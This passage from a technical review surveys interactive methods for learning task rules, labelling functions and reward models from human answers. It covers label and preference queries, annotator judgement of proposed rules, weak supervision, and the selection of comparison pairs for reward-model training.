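The learner can use a hint in two ways. It can *rank* the candidates, comparing its best rule first with rivals of the kind the hint suggests. Or it can *exclude* candidates, searching only among formulas that fit the hint and widening the search only if none of them agrees with the labels. The table shows the results on free sequences when the learner compared all rivals:

| Use of the hint | Labels, without and with a correct hint | Runs that found the target with a wrong hint |
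|---|---|---|
| Rank by type of problem | 16.2 → 16.0 | 100 of 100 |
| Exclude by type of problem | 16.2 → 14.6 | 74 of 100 |
| Exclude by stated requirement | 16.0 → 14.1 | 58 of 100 |

If the learner uses hints to rank candidates, a wrong hint changes only the order of the questions, because the target stays in the search. If it uses them to exclude candidates, a wrong hint can remove the target while leaving another formula that fits every label so far. The learner then settles on that formula instead of widening the search. In the simulated worlds, when the learner used hints about the type of problem to exclude candidates, correct hints reduced the labels needed by 16% (from 12.5 to 10.5), and wrong ones reduced the number of successful runs from 80 of 80 to 43.

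Only the risky hints noticeably reduced the number of labels needed. If a person states a wrong requirement one time in ten, about 4% of runs would end with the wrong rule, based on the failure rate in the table, and the other runs would need about two fewer labels. Some of these failures are small. In one run, the target was "*a* keeps happening until the end", the wrong hint was "*a* happens at least once", and the learner's rule differed from the target only on a behaviour with no steps.

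### The final check

The learner can finish with Angluin's random-label check, applied once, to its final rule. If the person's labels on P behaviours drawn at random from a chosen source all agree with the rule, then with confidence 1 − δ

error ≤ ln(1/δ) / P

where the error is the share of behaviours from that source that the rule gets wrong. At 95% confidence, 60 labels give a limit of 5%, and 300 labels give 1%.

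This check takes 60 labels, almost ten times the 6.2 that the learner needed after its initial sample. It is useful only when the learner stops before comparing all rivals or when the wanted rule might not be on the list.

Roy and Huang tried it on the runs in which the learner had compared only three rivals at a time. On free sequences it exposed all 44 wrong rules within 60 labels. In the simulated worlds it exposed only 3 of 135 within 60 labels and 21 within 300. The rules it missed were wrong on at most 0.2% of random behaviours, so the guarantee held. But a robot with a goal may regularly get into situations where two similar rules differ, even though a robot that acts at random seldom does.

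### What changes with real people

The simulated respondent never made a mistake, and the method depends on that because a single wrong label permanently eliminates the right rule. If a person gets 5% of labels wrong, with independent errors, the chance that 16 labels are all correct is 44%. If they get 10% wrong, the chance falls to 19%. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work.

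Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, had 27 people teach a robot to set a dinner table. Each participant was assigned an arrangement to teach, gave two demonstrations and then labelled three of the robot's own attempts, which the robot chose because it rated them about as likely to be acceptable as not. Afterwards the robot set the table correctly in every test for all 27 participants, but its most likely formula for the rule was exactly right for only 16. One reason for the gap is that the robot tried to satisfy many of its likely formulas at once, so it could behave acceptably while its rule was too strict. For example, a robot whose rule requires a fork will still set an acceptable table when the fork is optional. The exact rule matters if someone will use it for something else, such as judging another robot.

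People also seem to do better with examples that distinguish between formulas than with the formulas themselves. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK, which helps users choose between several formal versions of a written request by having them rate examples on which the versions differ. They tested it on text-search patterns, temporal logic and access-control policies. It worked significantly better than showing users the formulas, and it helped catch cases where none of the formulas was right. Prasad and colleagues also warn that answering many questions, even simple ones, tires people and leads to mistakes. The ten random labels at the start of Roy and Huang's runs could therefore be a burden.

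Another limitation is that Roy and Huang set the maximum formula size in each run to one more than the size of the target rule. A real user doesn't know the size of her rule in temporal logic, and a generous limit requires a lot of computation. With a limit of 9, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 GB of memory.

A size limit that is too low can exclude the intended rule, as happened in an earlier system. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes a system that generated up to five candidate formulas from a written command and one demonstration, then asked for labels on behaviours that distinguished them. With a size limit of 4, the intended rule was the top candidate in only 15 of 50 runs before any questions. After an average of 2.4 questions, the system found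 the rule in 38 runs. But it never found the rules for two tasks that needed formulas of size 5. Raising the limit fixed one of them. On the other, "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", the system still chose a shorter rule that required the items in that order, because the user's demonstration happened to collect them that way.

### Comparisons as well as labels

People may find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to say whether one is acceptable. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which comparisons were more accurate but less informative than acceptability labels. Its learner can ask either type of question, and the designer sets a penalty for each.

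To learn about acceptability from a comparison, the learner assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable behaviour to an acceptable one. If the person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B, the learner can delete every rule that allows B and forbids A. It keeps the rules that allow both, forbid both, or allow only A. If the four kinds of rule are equally common, three quarters of the rules remain, so the comparison gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label that halves the list. The answer "equally good" removes every rule that treats A and B differently, and "I can't compare them" removes none. Comparisons alone never eliminate the rules "everything is acceptable" and "nothing is acceptable", so the learner always needs some labels too.

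The assumption fails if, for example, a user prefers a fast delivery that breaks her pickup rule to a slow one that follows it. The learner would then delete the pickup rule even though it is correct.

Before each question, the learner finds the label request and the comparison that look likely to remove the most rules. It scores each by multiplying the question's cost by the share of rules that would remain, and favours the one with the lower score. It estimates this share both from the worst possible answer and from the results of earlier questions, and gradually gives more weight to whichever estimate has worked better. If a person keeps answering "I can't compare them", the learner therefore moves towards asking for labels.

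Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated respondents on seven standard benchmark rules for sequences. As labels became more expensive, the learner asked for fewer of them and more comparisons. But multiplying the numbers of questions by their costs shows that the mixture was not always cheaper. The table gives total costs for two of the seven rules, with a comparison costing 1:

| Cost of a label | Rule 4, labels only | Rule 4, mixed | Rule 5, labels only | Rule 5, mixed |
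|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 23.0 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 66.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 30.5 |
| 8 | 132.8 | 138.7 | 91.2 | 42.7 |

(The learner also received counterexamples to its proposed rules. Both versions needed the same number, so the table leaves them out.)

When a label cost eight times as much as a comparison, the mixture of labels and comparisons had a lower total cost for five of the seven rules. Nine comparisons replaced seven labels for rule 5, but 84 comparisons replaced ten labels for rule 4. The scoring method can also switch to comparisons too early. In the example with four equally common kinds of rule, it selects a comparison when a label costs more than 1.5 times as much, although one label gives as much information as about 2.4 comparisons.

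Unlike Roy and Huang's learner, this one can recover from some wrong answers by looking for answers that cannot all be true. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or she might prefer A to B after labelling A unacceptable and B acceptable. In the experiments, the software that searches for a consistent rule identified a set of conflicting answers, and the learner dropped them and continued. It could also show them to the person and ask her to correct them. The learner needed more questions as the share of wrong answers rose, partly because it can discard correct answers along with the wrong ones. It does not detect a wrong answer that fits some other rule on the list and conflicts with nothing else the person has said, so it may miss the errors of someone who consistently misunderstands the task.

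## Annotators who judge proposed labelling rules

Siu and colleagues asked people about rules that were hard to read, and a rule failed if even one plan that obeyed it could lose. Other rules are much easier to judge. For example, "A review that contains *terrible* is negative" is quick to read and useful even though it is sometimes wrong. Engineers call such a rule a labelling function, and they use many of them to avoid labelling thousands of texts by hand.

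Each rule labels only the texts it covers. If *terrible* appears in 2% of 160,000 product reviews, the rule labels 3,200 reviews. A program then combines the labels from many rules, giving more weight to the rules it estimates to be more accurate, and trains a classifier on the result. Researchers call this weak supervision. The classifier learns from the whole text of each review, so it can also label reviews that no rule covers.

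The program can estimate the accuracy of the rules without any true labels by measuring how often they agree. Suppose three rules are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. On reviews that all three cover, the 90% and 80% rules agree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), the 90% and 70% rules 66%, and the 80% and 70% rules 62%. If every rule is better than a coin toss, only those three accuracies can produce these agreement rates, so the program can calculate the accuracies from the rates. Because it then weights the rules by their estimated accuracy, a person approving a rule only has to judge that it is mostly right.

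People find it hard to write many labelling rules. Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, give an example from online newsgroups. Someone may realise that Salman Rushdie's name is a good sign that a post comes from the atheism group, but only after coming across a post about him. The researchers therefore had a program propose the rules and asked people only to judge them.

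### Choosing which rules to ask about

For text, their system pairs every word that is neither very rare nor very common with each possible label. This produces a long list of candidate rules such as "*boring* means negative" and "*boring* means positive". The user says whether she expects a rule to do better than random guessing on the texts it covers, or answers "I don't know". She can look at four texts that contain the word, but the instructions tell her to consider the rule before looking at them.

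The list is too long for anyone to judge all of it, so the system has to predict what she would say about the rest. It assumes that each rule has an unknown accuracy and that she is more likely to say yes to a more accurate rule. In the experiments, Boecking and colleagues used the simplest version of this assumption and set the chance of a yes equal to the accuracy. A rule that is right 70% of the time then has a 70% chance of a yes, and a useless rule that is right half of the time still has a 50% chance.

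Under this assumption, a single answer is weak evidence. If a rule is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate, a yes raises the probability that it is 90% accurate only from 50% to 64%, and the question yields 0.15 bits of information on average. The system makes up for this by learning from answers about similar rules. It describes each rule by the texts it labels, condenses that description to 150 numbers, and trains 50 small neural networks to predict the user's answers. A yes to *terrible* therefore raises the estimate for other words that tend to appear in the same reviews. The average of the 50 predictions is the rule's estimated accuracy μ, and their standard deviation σ measures its uncertainty.

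The system then asks about the rule with the highest score on

1.96σ − |μ − r|

where r is the accuracy a rule needs to be worth keeping, set at 0.7 in the experiments. The score is high when the estimate is uncertain and close to the threshold. Take three invented cases. If *terrible* has an estimated accuracy of 0.95 with a σ of 0.05, it scores −0.15. If *Tuesday* has an estimate of 0.50, also with a σ of 0.05, it scores −0.10. If *expected* has an estimate of 0.68 with a σ of 0.12, it scores 0.22, so the system asks about *expected*. It will almost certainly keep *terrible* and drop *Tuesday* whatever the user says about them.

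When the questions run out, the system keeps every rule with an estimated accuracy above 0.7, including rules that the user never saw. If there is a limit on the number of rules, it ranks those above the threshold by

(2α − 1) × l

where α is the accuracy and l is the coverage, the share of texts that the rule labels. Since 2α − 1 is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, the product measures how many more right labels than wrong ones the rule contributes. On 10,000 reviews, a rule that covers 1% of them with 95% accuracy gives 95 right labels and 5 wrong ones, a surplus of 90. A rule that covers 5% with 75% accuracy gives 375 right and 125 wrong, a surplus of 250, so it ranks higher. The program can count coverage itself, so it needs the person only for accuracy.

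Boecking and colleagues derived this ranking from a guarantee about the combined labels. For m independent rules with equal weights, the probability that the combined label of a text is right is at least

1 − exp(−S² / 2m)

where S is the sum of (2α − 1) × l over all the rules. With 1,000 rules that are each 80% accurate and cover 10% of the texts, S is 60 and the guaranteed minimum is 83%. Adding 1,000 rules that are no better than a coin toss leaves S unchanged but doubles m, and the minimum falls to 59%. This is why the system sets its threshold well above 50%. Real rules are not independent, because a reviewer who writes *terrible* may well write *awful* too, so the formula is only a guide to which rules to keep.

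The system also has a stricter version for organisations that, for security or legal reasons, may use only rules a person has checked. This version keeps only the rules the user approved, so a question about a borderline rule is often wasted. It therefore always asks about the rule the user is most likely to approve. This is the version Boecking and colleagues tested with people on text.

### Nine users and their response times

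Nine people with a computer science background judged rules for classifying Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. After 200 judgments, the researchers trained a classifier on the approved rules and measured how reliably it scored positive reviews above negative ones. A classifier trained on individual labels by ordinary active learning needed about 600 labels to match it on Amazon reviews and more than 1,000 on IMDB reviews.

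The researchers also timed their users. The table gives average times and what they imply for the total:

| Reviews | One rule | One label | 200 rules | Labels for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | 28 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| IMDB | 6.0 seconds | 24.3 seconds | 20 minutes | more than 6 hours 45 minutes |

Rules were faster to judge because the user reads one word instead of a whole review, and film reviews are long. Median times were shorter but showed the same pattern. The comparison probably understates the advantage of rules, because the 600 and 1,000 labels came from a simulated respondent who never made a mistake. People mislabelled about 2% of the Amazon reviews and 9% of the IMDB reviews, judged against the original ratings.

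The time advantage depends on the material. In a similar study with photographs, a rule gave the same label to a group of similar-looking images. To judge a rule, the user looked at a cluster of about eight images and 15 others like them. This took 8.8 seconds on average, while labelling a single photograph took 4.1 seconds.

In both studies, the users' answers produced classifiers about as good as those from a simulated respondent that was given the accuracy of every rule and approved those that were right at least 70% of the time. People needed about 100 questions to match it. They mostly approved obvious words, such as *superb* and *awful*, but some also recognised that *money* and *sent* are signs of a negative product review. However, this took no special expertise, since nearly everyone knows how people complain about a purchase. The version of the method tested on text also favours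 rules that it predicts people will approve, so they had fewer chances to approve a bad rule than they would with random proposals.

### Rules that start from a labelled example

Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, describe a system called INTERVAL that asks an expert to label a text, then uses that text to find rules for the expert to judge.

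The system chooses the text from a group of similar texts to which its current classifier gives mixed or uncertain labels. Suppose it picks a news story in which India's prime minister praises the international climate for the country's development, and the expert labels it "World" and not "Business", "Sports" or "Science and technology". INTERVAL then searches for rules that also label this story "World", cover at least 100 unlabelled stories, and are right at least 75% of the time on the labelled ones. In this case it found three:

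- The story contains "prime minister".
- A language model, asked to complete a sentence about the story's subject, suggests "politics".
- The story contains "international".

The expert approved the first two rules and rejected the third, because "international" also appears in other kinds of news, such as business. The system adds the approved rules and the new label to its training data, retrains the classifier and chooses the next text.

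Rules that use a language model can cover texts with no words in common. For example, a review that says the writer has been to a restaurant three times and will not go back doesn't contain *terrible*, but a language model may complete "Overall, the experience is…" with that word. INTERVAL can also use grammatical features and the presence of names or numbers, and it can join up to three conditions with "and". It needs the language model only to create the training data, and the final classifier takes the text directly as input.

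The system still needs a person to check the rules because it starts with only 20 labelled texts per category. With two categories, that is 40 texts, so a rule that covers 1% of all texts will match fewer than one of them on average. Its measured accuracy may therefore depend on a single example.

Karamanolakis and colleagues tested INTERVAL on six tasks, including spam, reviews, news topics and types of question. They gave each method the same 20 labels per category and a budget of 100 further questions. The table shows the average F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most members of a category and makes few false identifications:

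| What the expert answered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 68.0 |
| Questions about single-word rules (Boecking and colleagues' system) | 75.1 |
| Questions about examples | 76.1 |
| Questions about INTERVAL's rules | 78.2 |
| Questions about examples and INTERVAL's rules | 82.8 |
| Labels for the entire training set | 88.0 |

With only 10 questions, INTERVAL scored 76.2, about the same as the best label-only method with 100. After 250 questions it still led, 86.2 to 79.9. Asking about one rule per example gave most of the benefit. The score rose only to 83.0 with two rules per example and fell to 82.1 with five, because the extra rules used up questions and were less accurate or repeated what the system already had.

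These scores assume that judging a rule costs as much as labelling an example. To find the break-even cost, the researchers fixed the budget at the cost of 100 labels and made rules more expensive until INTERVAL did no better than labels alone. On average, a rule could cost as much as 5.2 labels. The break-even cost was only two labels for classifying questions but nine for Yelp reviews, where ten examples and ten rules used the whole budget and were together as good as 100 labels.

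Boecking and colleagues' timings are well below most of these limits. Judging a rule took about 0.8 times as long as labelling a review on Amazon and a quarter as long on IMDB, where INTERVAL would break even if judging a rule took as long as labelling eight reviews. Judging three joined conditions probably takes longer than judging one word, but the person has just read a text that the rule covers, which Karamanolakis and colleagues expect to save time.

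Karamanolakis and colleagues could not test this, because no people took part. Instead, a program answered every question using the true labels. It approved a rule if the rule's accuracy on the texts it covered was above a set threshold. The false-yes rate was therefore zero, except for any bad rules that passed this threshold. The break-even costs also apply only to an expert who can tell exactly how accurate a rule is. The researchers write that a test with real experts would have been too expensive.

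### Why single-word rules did worse

In the later test, Boecking and colleagues' system scored 75.1, a point below the best method that used only labels. In their own study, 200 rule judgments had matched at least 600 labels. The later test differed by allowing only 100 questions, including tasks with four and six categories, and giving every method a set of labels to start with. But Karamanolakis and colleagues' main explanation is that a list of single-word rules is too limited.

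They checked this by training classifiers on rules that no person had reviewed:

| Task | Single-word and short-phrase rules | Rules written by experts | INTERVAL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 54.9 | 80.2 | 86.1 |
| IMDB reviews | 49.1 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Types of question | 52.7 | 57.0 | 53.3 |
| News topics | 74.8 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Average of all six tasks | 64.6 | 76.8 | 77.5 |

The gap was large on reviews, where people can express the same opinion in many ways, and small on news topics, where a few words often identify the subject. INTERVAL's rules had almost no advantage on question types, which also had the lowest break-even cost.

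In the table of F1 scores, changing the kind of rule raised the result from 75.1 to 78.2, although the two systems also chose their rules differently. Adding questions about examples raised it by a further 4.6 points. A person can only approve rules that the system proposes, so her answers cannot make up for a poor list. Similarly, good questions could not help Chari and Pattanaik's learner when its language model almost never proposed the right rule. Weak supervision needs only enough fairly accurate rules, even if the right rule is not on the list, and labels can correct some of the remaining errors.

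Karamanolakis and colleagues also studied which rules a person should approve. For each task, they sampled more than 1,000 combinations of rule sets and training methods and measured how well the accuracy and coverage of the combined rules predicted the final classifier's score. With the weights on accuracy and coverage scaled to add up to 1, accuracy had a weight of 0.54 for news topics, between 0.70 and 0.80 for four other tasks, and 1.00 for spam text messages. Approving a broad but inaccurate rule therefore usually does more harm than rejecting a narrow but accurate one, so the rate of wrong approvals matters more than the rate of wrong rejections. INTERVAL's simulated expert gives no information about the rate of wrong approvals.

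### Can people tell how accurate a rule is?

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments unrelated to labelling. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The workers saw pairs of rules that a program had learned from data about poisonous mushrooms, film ratings, traffic accidents or the quality of life in cities, and said which rule in each pair seemed more plausible. For example, one rule might predict that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the other that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and a brown spore print.

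When the workers did not know how often each film rule was right, their preferences were unrelated to its accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.00, where 1 means that people always prefer the more accurate rule). The correlation rose to 0.24 among other workers who saw the figures, for example that a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films. The number of films each figure was based on still made no difference, so 53% of 55 films was as convincing as 53% of 1,000 would have been.

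Longer rules seemed more plausible in two of the four subjects, with correlations of 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. Length made no difference in the other two. This matters for a system like INTERVAL, which joins several conditions, because each added condition can only reduce the number of cases a rule covers. One explanation is that people misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups, but a rule about reviews containing *not* and *good* covers only those with both words. When the researchers added questions about this to the entrance quiz, the share of workers who failed rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

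A single condition that sounds relevant can also be enough to make people prefer a rule. In another experiment, the workers rated how strongly each condition pointed towards a good or bad result. For cities, the rating of a rule's most relevant condition predicted people's preference (0.31) about as well as the average rating of all its conditions (0.29). INTERVAL's simulated expert rejected "international means World news" because it had access to the true labels. A person judging by how relevant the word sounds might have approved it.

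These experiments are a harsh test of people's ability to judge rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose subjects that people understand but cannot judge reliably, told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct, and mostly paired rules of similar accuracy. Few people know, for example, which features of a city's history go with a high quality of life. Boecking and colleagues chose text tasks for which most English speakers could give sensible answers, and most people know what *terrible* means in a review. Before asking people to approve rules, a designer should therefore find out whether they know the subject well enough to judge.

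Showing annotators a rule's accuracy helps, but measuring it requires labelled data, and a figure from a few cases misleads people who ignore the number of cases. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, report that even psychologists who know statistics make this mistake. They recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100 films", because people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages.

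A program can also make the adjustment itself by ranking rules on the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably likely. A standard measure of this is the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, which is 34% for a rule that was right in two cases out of two and 89% for a rule that was right in 95 out of 100. With about 100 labelled cases for a rule, however, the program no longer needs a person to estimate the rule's accuracy.

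### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write the candidate rules, so the rules no longer have to follow a fixed pattern such as "contains this word". They can also label texts directly, which weakens the original case for labelling functions. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o was more accurate than the rule-based methods on six of seven datasets, and newer models are much stronger. Rules are still faster to run, and people can read them. The study's rule-based method was at least 56 times faster than a smaller language model, Llama 3 8B. Some rules written by a language model assigned the wrong label, and the study used a small number of labelled examples to repair them.

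*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of rules and labels with real people, which INTERVAL's researchers had not been able to do. The system lets users build rules from groups of phrases without programming. It can learn, for example, that a negation followed by an expression of support ("do not agree with") means opposition. It also picks out texts that are likely to be mislabelled. A language model suggests new rules and labels for these texts, and the user can accept the suggestions with one click.

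Thirty-six people took part in groups of nine. On 370 restaurant reviews, those who used DALL were about as accurate as those who labelled every review by hand, and clearly more accurate than those who wrote rules as computer code. On 10,000 short messages, DALL users reached 85% accuracy significantly faster than the others. In a further test with 18 of the participants, people did better when the system chose which texts to review than when they had only rules, and better still with the language model's suggestions. This agrees with INTERVAL's simulated result that rules and labels work best together. All the participants had a background in computer science. The tests measured the accuracy of the final labels, not how often people accepted a bad suggestion.

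Another approach uses automatic tests instead of a person to judge accuracy. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write text patterns that find personal information, such as names, dates and case numbers, in court decisions. The program tests each change on labelled text that the language model has not seen and keeps it only if the results are good enough. For types with a fixed format, such as dates, the F1 score fell from 74.2 to 63.2 when the language model revised its rules without this check, and rose to 83.5 with it. For types that depend on meaning, such as people and organisations, the check raised the score from 38.2 to 44.4.

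But the labelled text did not expose every bad rule. One pattern for quantities matched only two passages in it, and both were correct. On the test set, the same pattern also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, because they look like fractions, and the F1 score for quantities was only 5.7. The researchers read the rule, noticed the problem and told the system in one sentence that these were case numbers. The score rose to 35.6. Similar comments on two other rules raised their scores by 3.4 and 0.6 points. Neither gain is much larger than the three-point difference that Kovács and colleagues saw between repeated runs. The large gain came from a rule that had almost no labelled cases to test it and an exception that a reader who knew court documents could see at once.

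An annotator who gives a counterexample to a proposed rule, like the teacher in Angluin's model, provides more useful information than one who only approves it. Approval rates on their own are hard to interpret. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), the three researchers each judged 50 rules that a language model had written to separate easily confused categories of shopping query, and accepted 87.3% of them on average. They looked at sample queries from both categories and could reject a rule for being wrong, incomplete or unhelpful. But they were judging the output of their own system, and the figure doesn't measure how many rules were accurate. They recommend that experts in the subject approve such rules before they are used where mistakes have serious consequences.

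Experts with more at stake can be much harder to convince. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) asked security specialists whether they would be confident using each of a set of rules for detecting network attacks without changes. These rules were also written by language models, and the specialists judged only a few of them positively. One specialist thought that a rule needed "mostly tuning rather than rewriting from scratch" before it would be ready, a detail that a yes-or-no answer would have missed.

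## Choosing which answers to compare when training a reward model

Chatbot developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, without mentioning a rule. Developers can generate far more pairs than people have time to judge, so they need a way to choose which pairs to show.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same human choices and asked people about pairs on which the models disagreed. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this rule for simulated robots. It keeps 16 reward models and scores each pair by multiplying the share that prefers one option by the share that prefers the other, then by four. An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The person sees the pair only if the score is above 0.75, which means at least five models must prefer each option.

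But an even split may mean that eight models score one answer much higher and eight score the second much higher, in which case a person's choice is strong evidence against half of them. Or all 16 may score the answers as nearly equal, with half scoring each slightly higher, in which case the person's choice is close to random. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs a model of how people choose.

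### From scores to choices

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about sleeping pills. The one with a warning scores 2 and the one without scores 1, so the gap is 1 and the annotator picks the answer with the warning 73% of the time. With no gap, she picks each answer half the time. She picks the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

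Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If annotators pick the warning 95 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 2.9. If they then start picking the other answer, training narrows the gap.

Small gaps take many votes to detect. If annotators vote independently, a majority vote of 11 annotators has about a 95% chance of identifying the better answer when the gap is 1. When the gap is 0.1, reaching the same chance takes about 1,100 annotators.

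### Volume removal and information gain

Instead of a list of rules, the learner now has a spread of candidate reward functions, each with its own weights for features such as length, warnings or politeness. A popular way of choosing the next pair is volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer should remove the most probability from this spread. For two options, the score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

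where p is the chance that the person picks the first option, averaged over the candidates. The score peaks at 0.5 when p is one half.

Suppose the learner has two equally likely candidates. Either the user wants detailed answers or she wants brief ones. The table compares volume removal with expected information gain, which also subtracts the noise in her answers:

| Pair shown | Chance she picks the first, if she wants detail / brevity | Volume removal | Information gain |
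|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer twice | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Two long answers that differ by one sentence (gap 0.1) | 52.5% / 47.5% | 0.50 | 0.002 bits |
| A long answer and a short one (gap 3) | 95% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| A clear answer and a garbled one (gap 3 for everyone) | 95% / 95% | 0.09 | 0 bits |

Volume removal rejects the garbled answer, but it can't tell the other three pairs apart because it uses only the average p. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proved that no question scores higher under this method than one with identical options. The paper also notes that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to get stuck on another pair before it reaches an identical one.

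Their example is a household robot learning how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the range in half, but nobody can answer that reliably. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 2 or 8 would divide the range at the same point and be much easier to answer. Information gain favours such questions without an extra term for easiness, and takes about as much computation as volume removal.

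Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. Simulated users with 100 different reward functions answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Depending on the task, they gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. With an "about equal" option, wrong answers under information gain fell to between 1.1 and 1.7. Random pairs were nearly as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain. The learner made faster progress with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks.

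The researchers also ran studies with 15 people on the simulated car and tossing robot and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

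Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and proved that the robot should stop when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. Asking more questions would not help, because other answers never increase the information expected from a question.

Their rewards were weighted sums of a few chosen features. Information gain is harder to calculate for a neural network, which can have millions of weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a way to sample plausible versions of such a network so that the same rule still works.

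### Asking only what the decision depends on

Choosing comparisons by information gain can also waste questions. Suppose the candidate rewards for a tax adviser's chatbot differ in how much they value rhyme. A comparison of two poems might give almost a full bit of information, but no client will ever ask for a poem. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that information gain treats every weight in the reward as equally important, even though many different weights lead to the same behaviour.

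One alternative is the maximum-regret rule, which takes two probable candidates, finds the best behaviour under each, and measures how much is lost by mistaking one candidate for the other. Suppose a full explanation scores 5 and a checklist 1 under one candidate, and the scores are reversed under the other. Each mistake would lose 4 points, so the regret is 8 and the user is shown the explanation beside the checklist. If two candidates have the same best answer, the regret is zero and there is no need to distinguish them. The rule requires a program that can find the best behaviour for any reward, which is often impractical.

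Ellis and colleagues avoid this step. The designer supplies a measure of how alike two reward functions are for the purpose at hand, such as whether they rank behaviours in the same order. The learner then picks the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidate reward functions most alike on that measure. The questions can come from a different setting than the one where the reward will apply. For example, most people find it easier to compare two paragraphs than two scientific articles, so the learner can ask about paragraphs while measuring likeness on articles. In three experiments with simulated robots and text, the method did up to 85% better than choosing questions by information gain at learning rewards that transferred to a new setting.

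Much recent work on language models borrows from the statistical theory of experimental design. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adapts it to Bradley-Terry reward models and compares eight ways of scoring pairs of answers. A D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights, and a G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any single pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that neither suits a reward model used to pick the better of two answers, because it can be clear which answer is better even when it is very uncertain how much better it is.

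They score each pair by the width of its margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. Three invented pairs show how the rules differ:

| Estimated gap | Margin of error | Range | Margin minus gap | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | ±2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 | G-optimal design (widest margin) |
| 0.2 | ±0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 0.01 | ±0.1 | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.09 | Uncertainty sampling (closest to a tie) |

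The range for the top pair lies entirely above zero, so the winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, an older rule, chooses a pair of answers already known to be almost equal.

Zhao and Jun proved that the difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. A G-optimal learner compares all 100 pairs equally often until it has settled the hardest one. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it needs 100/0.1², or 10,000 answers, while their rule, which drops each pair once its winner is clear, needs 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

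Zhao and Jun tested their rule on a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless of two chatbot answers. They selected 50 comparisons at a time and trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with their rule predicted people's choices better than those trained with five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early on but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 requests. Judged by two other reward models, their rule's picks were better than those of all five alternatives, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

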